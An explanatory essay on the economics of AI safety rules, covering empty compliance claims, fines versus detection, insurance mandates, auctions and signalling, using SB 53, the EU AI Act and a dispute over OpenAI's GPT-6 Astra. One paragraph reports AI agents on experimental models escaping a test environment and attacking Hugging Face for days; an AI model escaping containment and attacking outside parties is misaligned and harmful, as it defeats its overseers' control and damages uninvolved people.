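# How AI developers respond to safety rules, and when claims of compliance replace risk reduction

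## What safety rules ask of AI developers, and what a developer weighs

A safety rule for artificial intelligence (AI) requires firms that build AI systems to take steps to lower the chance or size of harm from them. Some of these rules are laws, and others are promises that firms have made to governments or the public. Each rule changes what is profitable for a developer, though not always as its writers intended. A firm may respond by making its system safer, claiming to comply without changing anything, leaving the safety work to the businesses that buy its model, or asking for stricter rules that also bind its rivals. Economic models of this choice differ on whether a minimal rule lowers risk, changes nothing, or backfires, meaning that the finished product ends up less safe than it would have been with no rule.

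A dispute over the September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra, a model from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, shows the choice in practice. California's SB 53 law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document saying which risks they test for and what they will do at which thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, covers four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the system. It commits the company to giving every new model a tier from one to three for each risk. The documents released with Astra contained no tiers, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged at least three breaches of the law, each carrying a penalty of up to $1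 million. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that an older document, its Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its safety work.

Few people outside OpenAI can check how dangerous Astra is, or how hard the company looked for the danger before release, whereas anyone can check whether a document contains a tier.

### Why developers spend less on safety than society would want

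Safety investment is the money, computing power and time that a developer spends to reduce the chance or size of harm from its system. Developers left to themselves tend to invest too little, chiefly because much of the harm falls on other people. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. In July 2026, for example, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the environment flawed.

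A developer that expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes will spend less on safety than would be best for society. Suppose that spending s million dollars on safety reduces expected harm to 100/(1 + s) million dollars. The total cost to society, s + 100/(1 + s), is lowest at s = 9, where expected harm is $10 million. A developer that expects to pay for a quarter of the harm minimises s + 25/(1 + s) instead, so it spends $4 million and leaves expected harm of $20 million. If it expects to pay for one twenty-fifth, it spends $1 million and expected harm is $50 million.

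The size of that share depends a good deal on who gets hurt. When a faulty product injures its buyers, they stop buying it, and the lost sales give the firm some of the incentive for safety that courts would otherwise have to provide. Outsiders have no purchases to withhold, so legal liability has to provide more of that incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the economics of accidents to advanced AI, draws this contrast from the theoretical literature and adds that a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. This limit hardly matters for a large company and an ordinary accident, but after a catastrophe, even a court that assessed the damage perfectly could collect only part of it.

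Buyers cannot protect themselves well when they cannot judge how safe a product is. Which tests an AI developer ran and which it skipped is usually private information, known to the developer but not the customer. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further the seller's care tends to fall below the efficient level. Reputation can make up some of the shortfall, but less as competition grows.

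A developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes. After the July attack, OpenAI said that tighter security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", Fortune reported in August 2026. A firm short of money has even more reason to hurry, since it may go bankrupt from lack of sales long before it faces a lawsuit.

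Developers still invest in some safety because customers will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one model maker builds a general-purpose AI model and several competing application builders adapt it and sell the results. A builder might be a travel agency whose reputation suffers when its chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency will pay more for a safer model, so the model maker invests in safety to earn the higher fee. But because the two sides bargain over that fee, the model maker captures only part of the benefit it creates and may stop investing too soon. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, so it probably understates the shortfall in safety investment where the stakes are highest.

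Liability and reputation also motivate developers. California is seeking civil penalties and an injunction against OpenAI. The company said in August that it had paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place. Staff also influence developers, although their influence is harder to trace. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Employees who believe that can argue inside the firm, resign, or go to the authorities. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, count legal protection for whistleblowers among the main ways to make the industry more transparent.

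### Four kinds of rule

The most direct remedy is a required level of safety, or safety floor. Colorado's AI Act, enacted in May 2024, requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to take "reasonable care" that automated decisions do not discriminate unlawfully against consumers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) noted in March 2026 that the state had delayed the Act's start until at least that June. Courts have to interpret "reasonable care", whereas economic models usually treat the floor as a number, which makes its effect easy to see. In the calculation above, a floor of 3 does not affect a developer that already spends 4, while a floor of 6 reduces expected harm from 20 to about 14. A rule is weak when its floor is at or below what firms would do anyway, or when the expected penalty for ignoring it is smaller than the cost of obeying.

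A duty to disclose requires a firm to report facts but lets it choose its own level of safety. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, obliges companies to report serious incidents. What they must report depends on how the Act defines such an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that the definition for AI systems would probably not cover the Hugging Face attack, because "property" there seems to mean physical objects and the attack damaged none. The European Commission has acknowledged the mismatch in its guidelines on AI models.

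SB 53 is another type of rule. It requires a developer to follow its own published plan, and the developer decides what the plan contains. The Midas Project, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, objects that companies are therefore writing the standards that others use to grade them. The arrangement still has a practical appeal, because the companies hold much of the expertise that a regulator would need to write a better plan.

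The least binding safety rule is a voluntary pledge, which no court enforces. Under one set of international pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a dozen developers had published safety frameworks by early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares these frameworks, which differ considerably. Under Meta's, the company would stop developing a model that reached the highest risk level, while Nvidia's required a detailed risk assessment and an independent committee's approval at its own highest level.

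### What a developer can do about a rule

The writers of a safety rule hope that developers will respond by investing in safety. It costs less to issue a compliance claim, a statement that the firm meets the rule, and change nothing. Empty compliance is such a claim, or formal obedience to the rule, without any reduction in risk. The California Attorney General alleges, but has not proven, that OpenAI did something close to this by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies.

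Firms can also respond by shifting risk to others or avoiding the rules. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that firms under risk-based rules have reason to push risk onto downstream users and businesses, and to split up or relabel systems so that they fall below a regulatory threshold. Paz reasons from incentives and offers no measurements, so the paper doesn't show how often firms do either. Several rules cover a model only if its training used more than a set amount of computation, but developers can now make a model more capable by using more computation when it answers questions, which doesn't count toward that threshold. A firm can also move to a country with laxer rules.

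Sometimes a developer falls outside a rule's scope without trying to. Pho (2026) found in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July attack. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

A strict rule may also drive a firm out of the market. Without a rule, the developer that bears a quarter of the harm has costs of 9 million dollars: 4 million for safety and 5 million for its share of the harm. A floor of 6 million on safety spending raises the total to about 9.6 million. If the product earns 9.3 million before these costs, the developer would lose money under the rule and does better to withdraw it. Tsoy reaches the same conclusion in a fuller model, where strict floors can lead application builders to give up the AI model or its maker to stop selling it. Whether that makes the public safer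 depends on what people use instead.

Finally, a developer can try to weaken or strengthen the rule. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. OpenAI had opposed the bill, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

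### The choice as a game

Which of these responses serves a developer best depends on what customers, rivals and regulators do, and their choices depend in turn on what the developer does. Economists call such a situation a game. They describe it by listing the players, the moves open to each, the order of the moves, what each player knows when moving, and what each gains or loses at the end. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome may be bad for everyone.

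In a simple example, a developer offers a hospital a diagnostic tool at a price of 5. Testing the tool properly costs the developer 2. The tool is worth 8 to the hospital if it has been tested and 3 if not. The developer first decides whether to test the tool, and the hospital then decides whether to buy it.

Suppose the hospital can see whether the developer ran the tests. We can solve the game by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then the move before it. The hospital would gain 3 by buying a tested tool and lose 2 by buying an untested one, so it buys only if the tool was tested. The developer can foresee this. It gets 5 − 2 = 3 if it tests and nothing if it doesn't, so it tests.

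In the second version, only the developer knows whether it ran the tests, so the hospital can't make its purchase depend on them. If the hospital buys, the developer earns 5 by skipping the tests and 3 by running them, so it skips them. The hospital anticipates this and declines to buy. In the only equilibrium, the developer doesn't test, the hospital doesn't buy, and both get nothing, although a sale with testing would have given each of them 3. Testing costs the same in both versions, so private information alone prevents the deal. The developer can't restore the deal by saying it ran the tests if a developer that skipped them would say the same.

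Tsoy applies the same method to a longer chain. The model maker chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with application builders over fees. The builders then make their own safety investments and compete for customers. Solving from the last stage to the first, Tsoy finds that builders invest less in safety when the model maker invests more, but never by enough to lower the total. A minimum safety level for the finished product doesn't change investment if builders would meet it anyway. A higher minimum raises total investment, provided that firms stay in the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which in the hospital example would mean that someone can always see the tests.

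### Obeying the text, informing outsiders, lowering risk

The Astra dispute shows that complying with a safety rule, informing outsiders and reducing risk are separate achievements, though debates about safety rules often treat them as one. If OpenAI published four risk tiers for the model, it would answer the Midas Project's complaint about missing tiers. Outsiders would learn something about the danger only if the tiers rested on tests that could have come out differently. The model would be safer only if a tier triggered a safeguard that the company did not already have. Conversely, pausing work on a dangerous model until the security around it improves plausibly lowers risk even if no law requires the pause.

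SB 53 is mainly meant to produce information. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies the power to verify what the companies say, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*. The hope is that better evidence will lead to better policy later.

Accurate information can still add to the danger. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn people who could defend against it. The warning helps the defenders, but it also signals to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress, and the competitor may make its next investment sooner. The most advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. In some conditions, a subsidy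 for reporting increases the number of warnings but also makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. The result is theoretical, and the strength of the effect among real laboratories is unknown.

Direct evidence on risk is the scarcest kind. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it was too early to assess in detail how laws such as SB 53 affect developers' practices or actual harm. Few outsiders had yet examined whether developers follow their own frameworks, and there were no standard external audits for checking this.

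## How one developer chooses between real safety work, an empty claim and silence

A developer facing a safety rule or pledge has three basic options: do the safety work and announce it, claim to have done it without doing it, or say nothing. A simple model of this choice has four quantities. Doing the safety work costs the developer k. Convincing outsiders that it complies brings a gain, B, perhaps through contracts with cautious customers or easier dealings with officials. B depends on how much outsiders trust the claim. If the claim is false, q is the chance that someone exposes it and F is the resulting penalty.

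Doing the work and announcing it is worth B − k. A false claim is worth B − qF on average, because the developer always gains B but pays the penalty F only with probability q. Silence is worth 0. The developer in this model cares only about its average profit, and for now it keeps B even if someone later exposes the lie.

The developer gives up k by doing real safety work, qF by making a false claim, and B by staying silent. It chooses the option with the smallest loss, so it does the work when k is the smallest of the three, makes a false claim when qF is smallest, and stays silent when B is smallest.

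In a hypothetical case, the benefit B is $50 million, the cost of real compliance k is $20 million, the chance of detection q is 0.1 and the penalty F is $1 million. The false claim costs $100,000 on average and nets $49.9 million, while real compliance nets $30 million. At that detection rate, the penalty would have to be at least $200 million for real compliance to pay as well as the false claim. Better detection alone would not be enough, because a penalty smaller than k can never make a false claim cost more than real compliance. Even if inspectors caught every false claim, the developer would lose $1 million and keep $49 million.

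Silence becomes attractive when few people care about the claim. Suppose B is only $50,000 and the other numbers stay the same. A false claim now loses $50,000 on average, so the developer says nothing. Then a new law requires every developer to publish a safety plan or face a $1 million fine. Anyone can spot a missing plan, so a silent developer can expect to pay nearly the whole fine. It does better to publish a false plan and lose $50,000 on average. The law has produced empty compliance because a missing plan is much easier to detect than a false one.

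The detection rate, q, is several chances multiplied together. Someone has to notice the false claim, an official has to pursue it, and a court has to agree. If each step has a 50% chance, q is only 12.5%. The rate also varies between the requirements of a single rule. Outsiders will notice a missing document at once but may never learn of a skipped test, and the document usually costs far less to produce than the test. A $1 million fine may therefore be large enough to make a developer publish a safety plan but much too small to make it run the tests in the plan.

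A developer caught making an empty claim may also lose the trust that made the claim valuable. If it loses the whole $50 million gain as well as paying the fine, F rises from $1 million to $51 million. At a 10% detection rate the expected penalty is then $5.1 million, still well below the $20 million cost of doing the work. The detection rate would have to reach about 39% before doing the work became cheaper than lying. In this example, lost trust is a much larger penalty than the fine, but only if customers hear about the lie and care.

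### Bigger fines or better detection

The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning behind this model in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the likely punishment. To an offender who cares only about averages, a 10% chance of a $200 million fine is as bad as a certain fine of $20 million. But to catch more offenders, the public must pay for inspectors and lawyers, whereas a larger fine mostly moves money from the offender to the state. Becker's analysis therefore favours raising fines before paying for more detection, at least where offenders can pay.

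Many developers can't pay very large fines. A start-up with $100 million in assets can lose no more from a $200 million fine than from a $100 million one, so at a 10% detection rate its expected loss is at most $10 million, however large the fine. To deter it from skipping $20 million of safety work, a regulator would have to catch at least one false claim in five. Courts and legislators also dislike ruinous fines for small breaches. Detection therefore matters more than Becker's argument suggests, and independent auditors are one way to improve it.

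### What current laws can charge

Fines under American state laws are low. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. The penalty applies to developers that fail to publish a required document, make false statements, fail to report an incident or break their own safety framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). According to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), these duties fall on developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine for one violation is therefore less than 0.2% of any covered developer's yearly revenue.

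An earlier version of the bill would have done more to deter false claims, because it set the maximum penalty at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators cut the penalty and dropped the audits in response to the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also exempted false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, which protects honest mistakes but makes a lie harder to prove. In the model, cutting the penalty lowered F, dropping the audits removed a likely source of a higher q, and the exemption probably lowered q.

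New York's RAISE Act originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has adopted the same amounts. Unlike California and New York, it will also require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

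The European Union can impose far larger fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the AI Act's current text on providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses. The Commission may fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they break the rules intentionally or negligently. Giving the Commission misleading information is an offence in itself.

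The table below applies these ceilings to the invented developer whose safety work costs 20 million, treating one euro as one dollar. The last column shows how often a regulator would have to catch false claims for the maximum fine on one violation to deter them.

| Law | Maximum fine | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | Not even 100% is enough |
| New York (from January 2027) and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not even 100% is enough |
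| EU, turnover up to €500 million | €15 million | Not even 100% is enough |
| EU, turnover of €2 billion | €60 million | 33% |
| EU, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | 3.3% |

The table makes the EU's rules look somewhat stronger than they are. A company with ten times the turnover probably has to spend more on real compliance too, and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so few are likely to reach the maximum. The American figures could rise if courts counted many violations separately, but at a 10% detection rate the hypothetical developer would have to expect 200 violations at $1 million each before the penalties changed its choice.

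Losing the right to sell could hurt a developer more than any of these fines. The EU can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports. A developer with €2 billion in annual sales there would lose about €500 million from a three-month ban.

Providers of the most advanced models had to follow the rules from August 2025, but the European Commission could not use these powers to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after that date. Such requests probably raise q, the chance that a false claim is caught, because a developer must now either support its claims with documents or risk a second offence by giving a misleading answer. How often the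 office will catch false claims is not yet known.

### The developer's own accidents

So far the only reason to do the safety work has been the penalty for lying about it, but the developer also bears some of the harm from an accident. Suppose an accident would cost it $600 million in damages and lost business, and the $20 million of safety work cuts the chance of one from 2% to 0.5%. The developer's expected loss falls from $12 million to $3 million, so the net cost of real compliance is $11 million. At a 10% detection rate, a penalty of $110 million is then enough to deter a false claim, instead of $200 million. If the work saved the developer more than $20 million, it would have reason to do the work without any rule.

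The same comparison explains how a safety floor works. The developer in the earlier example, which bears a quarter of the harm it causes, does best by spending $4 million on safety. Raising its spending from $3 million to $4 million cuts its expected accident costs by $1.25 million, which is more than the extra $1 million it spends. Going from $4 million to $5 million would cut them by only about $0.83 million, so it stops at $4 million.

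A floor of 3 changes nothing for a developer acting alone, because cutting back to it would lose the developer more from accidents than it saved. But when several firms share the safety work on one product, a low floor can change what each expects from the others.

Under a floor of $6 million, the developer will spend only $6 million, since a seventh million would save it only about $0.45 million. Firms with quite different preferences can therefore end up spending the same amount, which economists call bunching. For example, four developers might spend $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and $6 million without a floor, because they expect to pay for different shares of the harm. A floor of $4 million would raise the first two to exactly $4 million and leave the others unchanged.

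The floor reduces the least careful developer's expected harm from $50 million to $20 million, but the most careful developer's stays at about $14 million. The floor also hides differences between developers, because an outsider who sees three of them each spending $4 million can't tell which would have spent that much anyway and which would cut back as soon as the rule ended.

This assumes that firms obey the spending floor. A $6 million floor leaves the developer that prefers to spend $4 million about $0.57 million worse off, so it will obey only if it expects to pay more than that in fines if it doesn't. With a maximum fine of $1 million, a regulator would have to catch it at least 57% of the time. At a 10% detection rate, the same fine can enforce a floor of only about $4.8 million. If the floor is any higher, the developer ignores it and goes back to spending $4 million. The best level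 for society in this example is $9 million, which a $1 million fine could not enforce even if the regulator caught every violation.

### Rewarding firms that exceed the floor

One way to stop firms from doing only the minimum is to pay them for exceeding it. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) start from a baseline in which a regulator tests each model and allows its release if it reaches a threshold. They prove that every participating firm spends exactly what it costs to pass. Firms stay out if releasing their model is worth less to them than that cost.

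Their alternative adds a competition. The regulator announces a compliance threshold, a release date and an extra reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Each firm then spends as much as it chooses to make its model compliant and submits it. The regulator rejects models below the threshold and pairs up the rest at random. Both models in a pair may go on the market, but only the more compliant one earns the reward. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers can't recover what they spent.

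Firms now have a reason to spend more than the minimum, and those that value the reward most spend the most. Suppose every firm finds it worthwhile to enter and values the reward at between $0 and $10 million, with all values equally likely. Under the paper's formula, a firm that values it at $v million spends $v²/20 million more than the threshold requires. A firm that values it at $6 million therefore spends an extra $1.8 million. It outbids 60% of its possible rivals, so its expected reward is $3.6 million, which exceeds its extra spending by $1.8 million. Spending more would raise its chance of winning by too little to cover the cost.

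Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15% over the baseline. These figures come from calculations that assume firms' valuations follow either a uniform or a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and no real firms took part. The gain in participation nearly disappears when the threshold is very cheap to meet, because every firm enters anyway, or very expensive, because none do.

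The one experiment with trained models tests a narrower assumption, that greater compliance costs more. The researchers trained image classifiers on photographs of faces and raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%. A measure of how much error rates differed between racial groups fell from about 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness, which is much easier to measure than the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon.

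The auction's design assumes that the regulator's own tests will, on average, give the same score as the developer's, so a false claim fails immediately and q is in effect 1. The auction needs a measure that reliable for whatever it rewards. It is therefore a remedy for bunching but does little to prevent empty compliance. If developers can raise their scores without making their models safer, a prize for high scores will reward them for doing so.

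### Making developers insure against accidents

Liability deters less when a firm owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a firm has $500 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $10 billion of harm. Safety work costing $20 million would halve that chance, preventing $50 million of harm on average. But the firm can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss would fall only from $5 million to $2.5 million, and it would skip the work.

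Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. If the firm must insure against the full $10 billion, a premium that just covers the risk is $100 million without the safety work and $50 million with it. The firm saves $50 million in premiums by spending $20 million on the work. The insurer, unlike the firm, pays for all the damage, so it has good reason to check whether the work was real.

The arrangement fails if the insurer can't see what the firm does. The insurer then charges the same premium however careful the firm is, and the firm loses even the small incentive it had before, because someone else now pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* states that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. An insurer can inspect the firm, set its premium individually, make it bear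 part of each loss, or refuse to pay if it broke the policy's safety conditions.

Insurers have a mixed record of improving safety. Some have enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research. Others have helped produce empty compliance by charging too little for risk in order to win customers, or by encouraging policyholders to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability.

For the most advanced AI, the paper recommends an insurance mandate that covers a few major developers and focuses on the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It argues that a single specialised insurer would work best, ideally a mutual (one owned by its policyholders). The mandate would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, because the company would effectively still bear the risk. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although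 it did not fund the research.

The effect of an insurance mandate depends heavily on how much cover it requires. If the firm in the example had to insure against only the first $1 billion of damage, the safety work would cut its premium by $5 million and its own expected loss by another $2.5 million, which is not enough to justify spending $20 million. Under a mandate with a low limit, a developer could therefore show the public a certificate of insurance without changing its safety work.

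### Making compliance cheaper

Fines and insurance make unsafe choices more expensive. AI may also make the safe choice cheaper, which would lower k in the model. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that compliance will become cheaper as AI systems take over much of the computer-based work that safety rules require, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, searching for flaws in their safeguards, monitoring for incidents and filing reports.

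If automation cut the invented developer's cost from $20 million to $2 million, the penalty needed to keep it honest at a 10% detection rate would fall from $200 million to $20 million, which is still far above the American maximums. For a $1 million fine to keep it honest, its cost would have to fall below $100,000.

Automation won't reduce every cost. A software agent can't guard a data centre, and some tests need people to probe a model. If a rule made developers wait six months before distributing a new model, automation wouldn't shorten the wait. O'Keefe and Frazier offer a forecast and don't measure what any of these tasks costs an AI developer today.

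Which costs fall first also matters. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from the substantive cost of changing a product to meet a standard. If AI makes only the paperwork cheaper, k hardly changes when most of the expense comes from safeguards or delay. But a developer with no safety work to report can now produce a convincing safety document in minutes, which may make false claims harder to catch. Regulators could use AI to check those documents, and the paper argues that automation works best when both sides have it.

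The paper's most original proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until AI can do most of the work of complying. The paper's example is a law against exporting models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models with error rates of no more than 1%, for no more than $10,000 per model. A trigger would cap the cost of compliance for every company, whereas laws like SB 53 limit the burden by exempting smaller ones.

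O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the rule may come too late. Models could learn to help engineer pathogens before anyone builds a cheap and accurate test for that ability, and the law would not yet apply when the danger arrived. The test could also be dangerous, since someone could use its results to train a model that is good at engineering pathogens.

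## When a claim of compliance tells outsiders anything

A hospital considering an AI diagnostic tool may read that its developer follows a recognised safety standard. The hospital learns something from this claim only if a careless developer would have been less likely to make it. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when an observable act can convey this kind of information, using education as his main example. Employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. If less able people find a degree so hard to earn that it isn't worth the effort, employers can use it to identify able applicants, even if those applicants learned nothing useful while studying.

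Economists call such an act a signal. It completely separates careful developers from careless ones when a careless developer would lose more by sending the signal than it would gain from being believed, while a careful developer would still benefit overall.

### How hard a standard has to be

In a hypothetical market, a developer gets $10 million if customers believe it is careful and nothing if they believe it is careless. Forty per cent of developers are careful. When customers can't tell which ones, they pay for the average, so every developer gets $4 million. An industry body then offers a standard of difficulty t. Meeting it costs a careful developer t million dollars and a careless one 2.5 times as much, because the careful developer already keeps most of the test records the standard requires.

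When the standard is easy (t = 1), careless developers claim to meet it too. If only careful developers made the claim, it would be worth $10 million, and a careless developer could earn it for $2.5 million. Once everyone makes it, the claim is worth only the $4 million average, but a careless developer still nets $1.5 million. A developer that stayed silent would look careless and get nothing. Outsiders therefore learn nothing from the claims, an outcome called pooling.

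At t = 5, a careless developer would have to spend $12.5 million to gain $10 million, so it makes no claim. A careful developer spends $5 million for the same gain and comes out $5 million ahead. This outcome, in which only careful developers claim compliance, is called separating. Full separation requires t to be above 4, so that a careless developer's cost of 2.5t million dollars exceeds the $10 million gain. It also requires t to be at most 10, because a careful developer won't spend more on a claim than the claim is worth.

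| Difficulty t | Cost to a careful developer | Cost to a careless developer | Who claims | Chance that a claimant is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $2.5 million | Everyone | 40% |
| 3 | $3 million | $7.5 million | All careful and 22% of careless developers | 75% |
| 5 | $5 million | $12.5 million | Only careful developers | 100% |
| 12 | $12 million | $30 million | No one | No claims |

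A moderately difficult standard gives outsiders partial information. At t = 3, careless developers start claiming compliance as long as a claim is worth more than the $7.5 million it costs them. Each one that does so makes claims less believable and therefore less valuable. No more do so once customers think a claimant has a 75% chance of being careful, because a claim is then worth exactly $7.5 million.

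A claim of compliance helps outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones only if it costs careless developers sufficiently more to make. A press release costs both the same, so outsiders can't use it to distinguish them. A penalty for false claims can create the needed difference, because only careless developers expect to pay it. If the claim itself is free, the expected penalty (qF in the earlier model) has to exceed the $10 million gain from being believed.

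The gap can also shrink over time. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to make compliance much cheaper. If automation cut both developers' costs for the t = 5 standard by 80%, they would pay $1 million and $2.5 million, the same as for the easy standard, and everyone would claim compliance again. Whoever runs the standard would have to keep raising it so that claims remained as informative.

### Sorting developers without making them safer

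A signal can work perfectly without reducing risk. In a market of 100 developers, the 40 careful ones spend a total of $200 million to meet the t = 5 standard. Customers now know which developers are careful, but no developer's safety has changed.

Careful developers may even regret that the standard exists. Each earned $4 million without it, when customers treated every firm as average, but nets only $2 million with a standard at t = 8. A careful developer that skipped the standard alone would earn even less, because customers would assume it was careless.

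A claim of compliance doesn't reduce risk by itself. Customers may move their business to careful developers, or careless developers may become careful to earn the reward. Money spent on meeting the standard may also pay for work that makes a system safer, such as tests that find flaws the developer then fixes. This last route is the most dependable because it doesn't rely on customers, who give developers little reward for protecting strangers.

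### When an official label hides differences

A very easy standard can be worse than uninformative, because it can displace a harder standard that rewarded care. Suppose customers rely on the t = 5 standard, under which careful developers net $5 million and careless ones nothing. The government then introduces an official safety label with a difficulty of t = 1, and customers accept it as enough proof and stop asking about the older standard. Every developer earns the label, so careful ones now net $3 million and careless ones $1.5 million. The reward for being careful has dropped from $5 million to $1.5 million.

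The rule has backfired even though every firm obeys it, because a developer that could become careful by spending $3 million on safety would have gained from doing so before the label but would now lose.

The argument depends on customers checking the label instead of the older standard. If they check both, careful developers can still prove that they passed the harder one, and the label hides nothing. But the label can cause trouble even if only some customers ignore the older standard, as a purchasing department might if it needs just one certificate for its files. Those customers pay every firm the same, so passing the harder standard brings in money only from customers who ask for it. If half of all customers ask, passing brings in $5 million, which just covers the cost. If fewer ask, careful developers stop taking the test, and the customers who asked for it lose that information too.

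The argument fails if customers couldn't already see differences between developers, because the label then hides no differences from them. It is also weaker if the label has several grades, or if the label forces the worst developers to improve by enough to outweigh the lost reward for the best ones.

SB 53 requires every developer it covers to publish a safety framework, so having one, like having the easy label, doesn't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. Customers can still learn something by reading the frameworks.

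### What developers' own statements convey

Safety-washing means misleading people into thinking that an AI system is safe, or that its developer puts safety first. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", its environmental counterpart. Empty compliance can be a form of safety-washing, but a developer can also safety-wash where no rule exists, and can do so without saying anything false.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI developers' statements and conduct. In this account, a signal's meaning depends on how reliably it accompanies certain behaviour, whatever its wording. A set of ethical principles can therefore be honest but useless as a signal, because the employees who wrote it may mean every word while commercial pressure leads the company to act differently. Since outsiders can't observe intentions, Rosenstock recommends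 looking for signals that are hard to fake.

The standard examples come from biology. A Thomson's gazelle that jumps high in front of a predator shows that it is agile, and a slow gazelle can't easily copy the jump. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have the same colours. Rosenstock argues that where a signal is easy to fake, making it burdensome to send can also make it reliable, provided that the burden on honest senders isn't too great. In a competitive market, that burden may have to be small.

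An expensive act isn't always informative, though. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports a disclosure from the prospectus that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in October 2026 for its share sale. The company had delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved protection against theft. The delay was expensive, but it would probably have cost a careless developer about as much, and Anthropic also had a commercial reason to protect its intellectual property. The delay is good evidence that the company takes theft seriously, but weaker evidence that it is cautious in general.

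A company may also want different audiences to believe different things. Anthropic warns investors in the same filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, in order to sound like a normal business (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If he is right, a reputation for costly caution helps Anthropic less with investors than with worried customers or officials.

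Signals also lose their meaning when people reward them. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A colonial bounty on dead cobras, meant to reduce their number, encouraged people to breed them. Vague terms, such as "safe" and "responsible", are especially easy to weaken. Customers soon notice a trader who sells two kilograms of rice as five, but a trader who gradually shrinks a loosely defined "unit" can go on for years.

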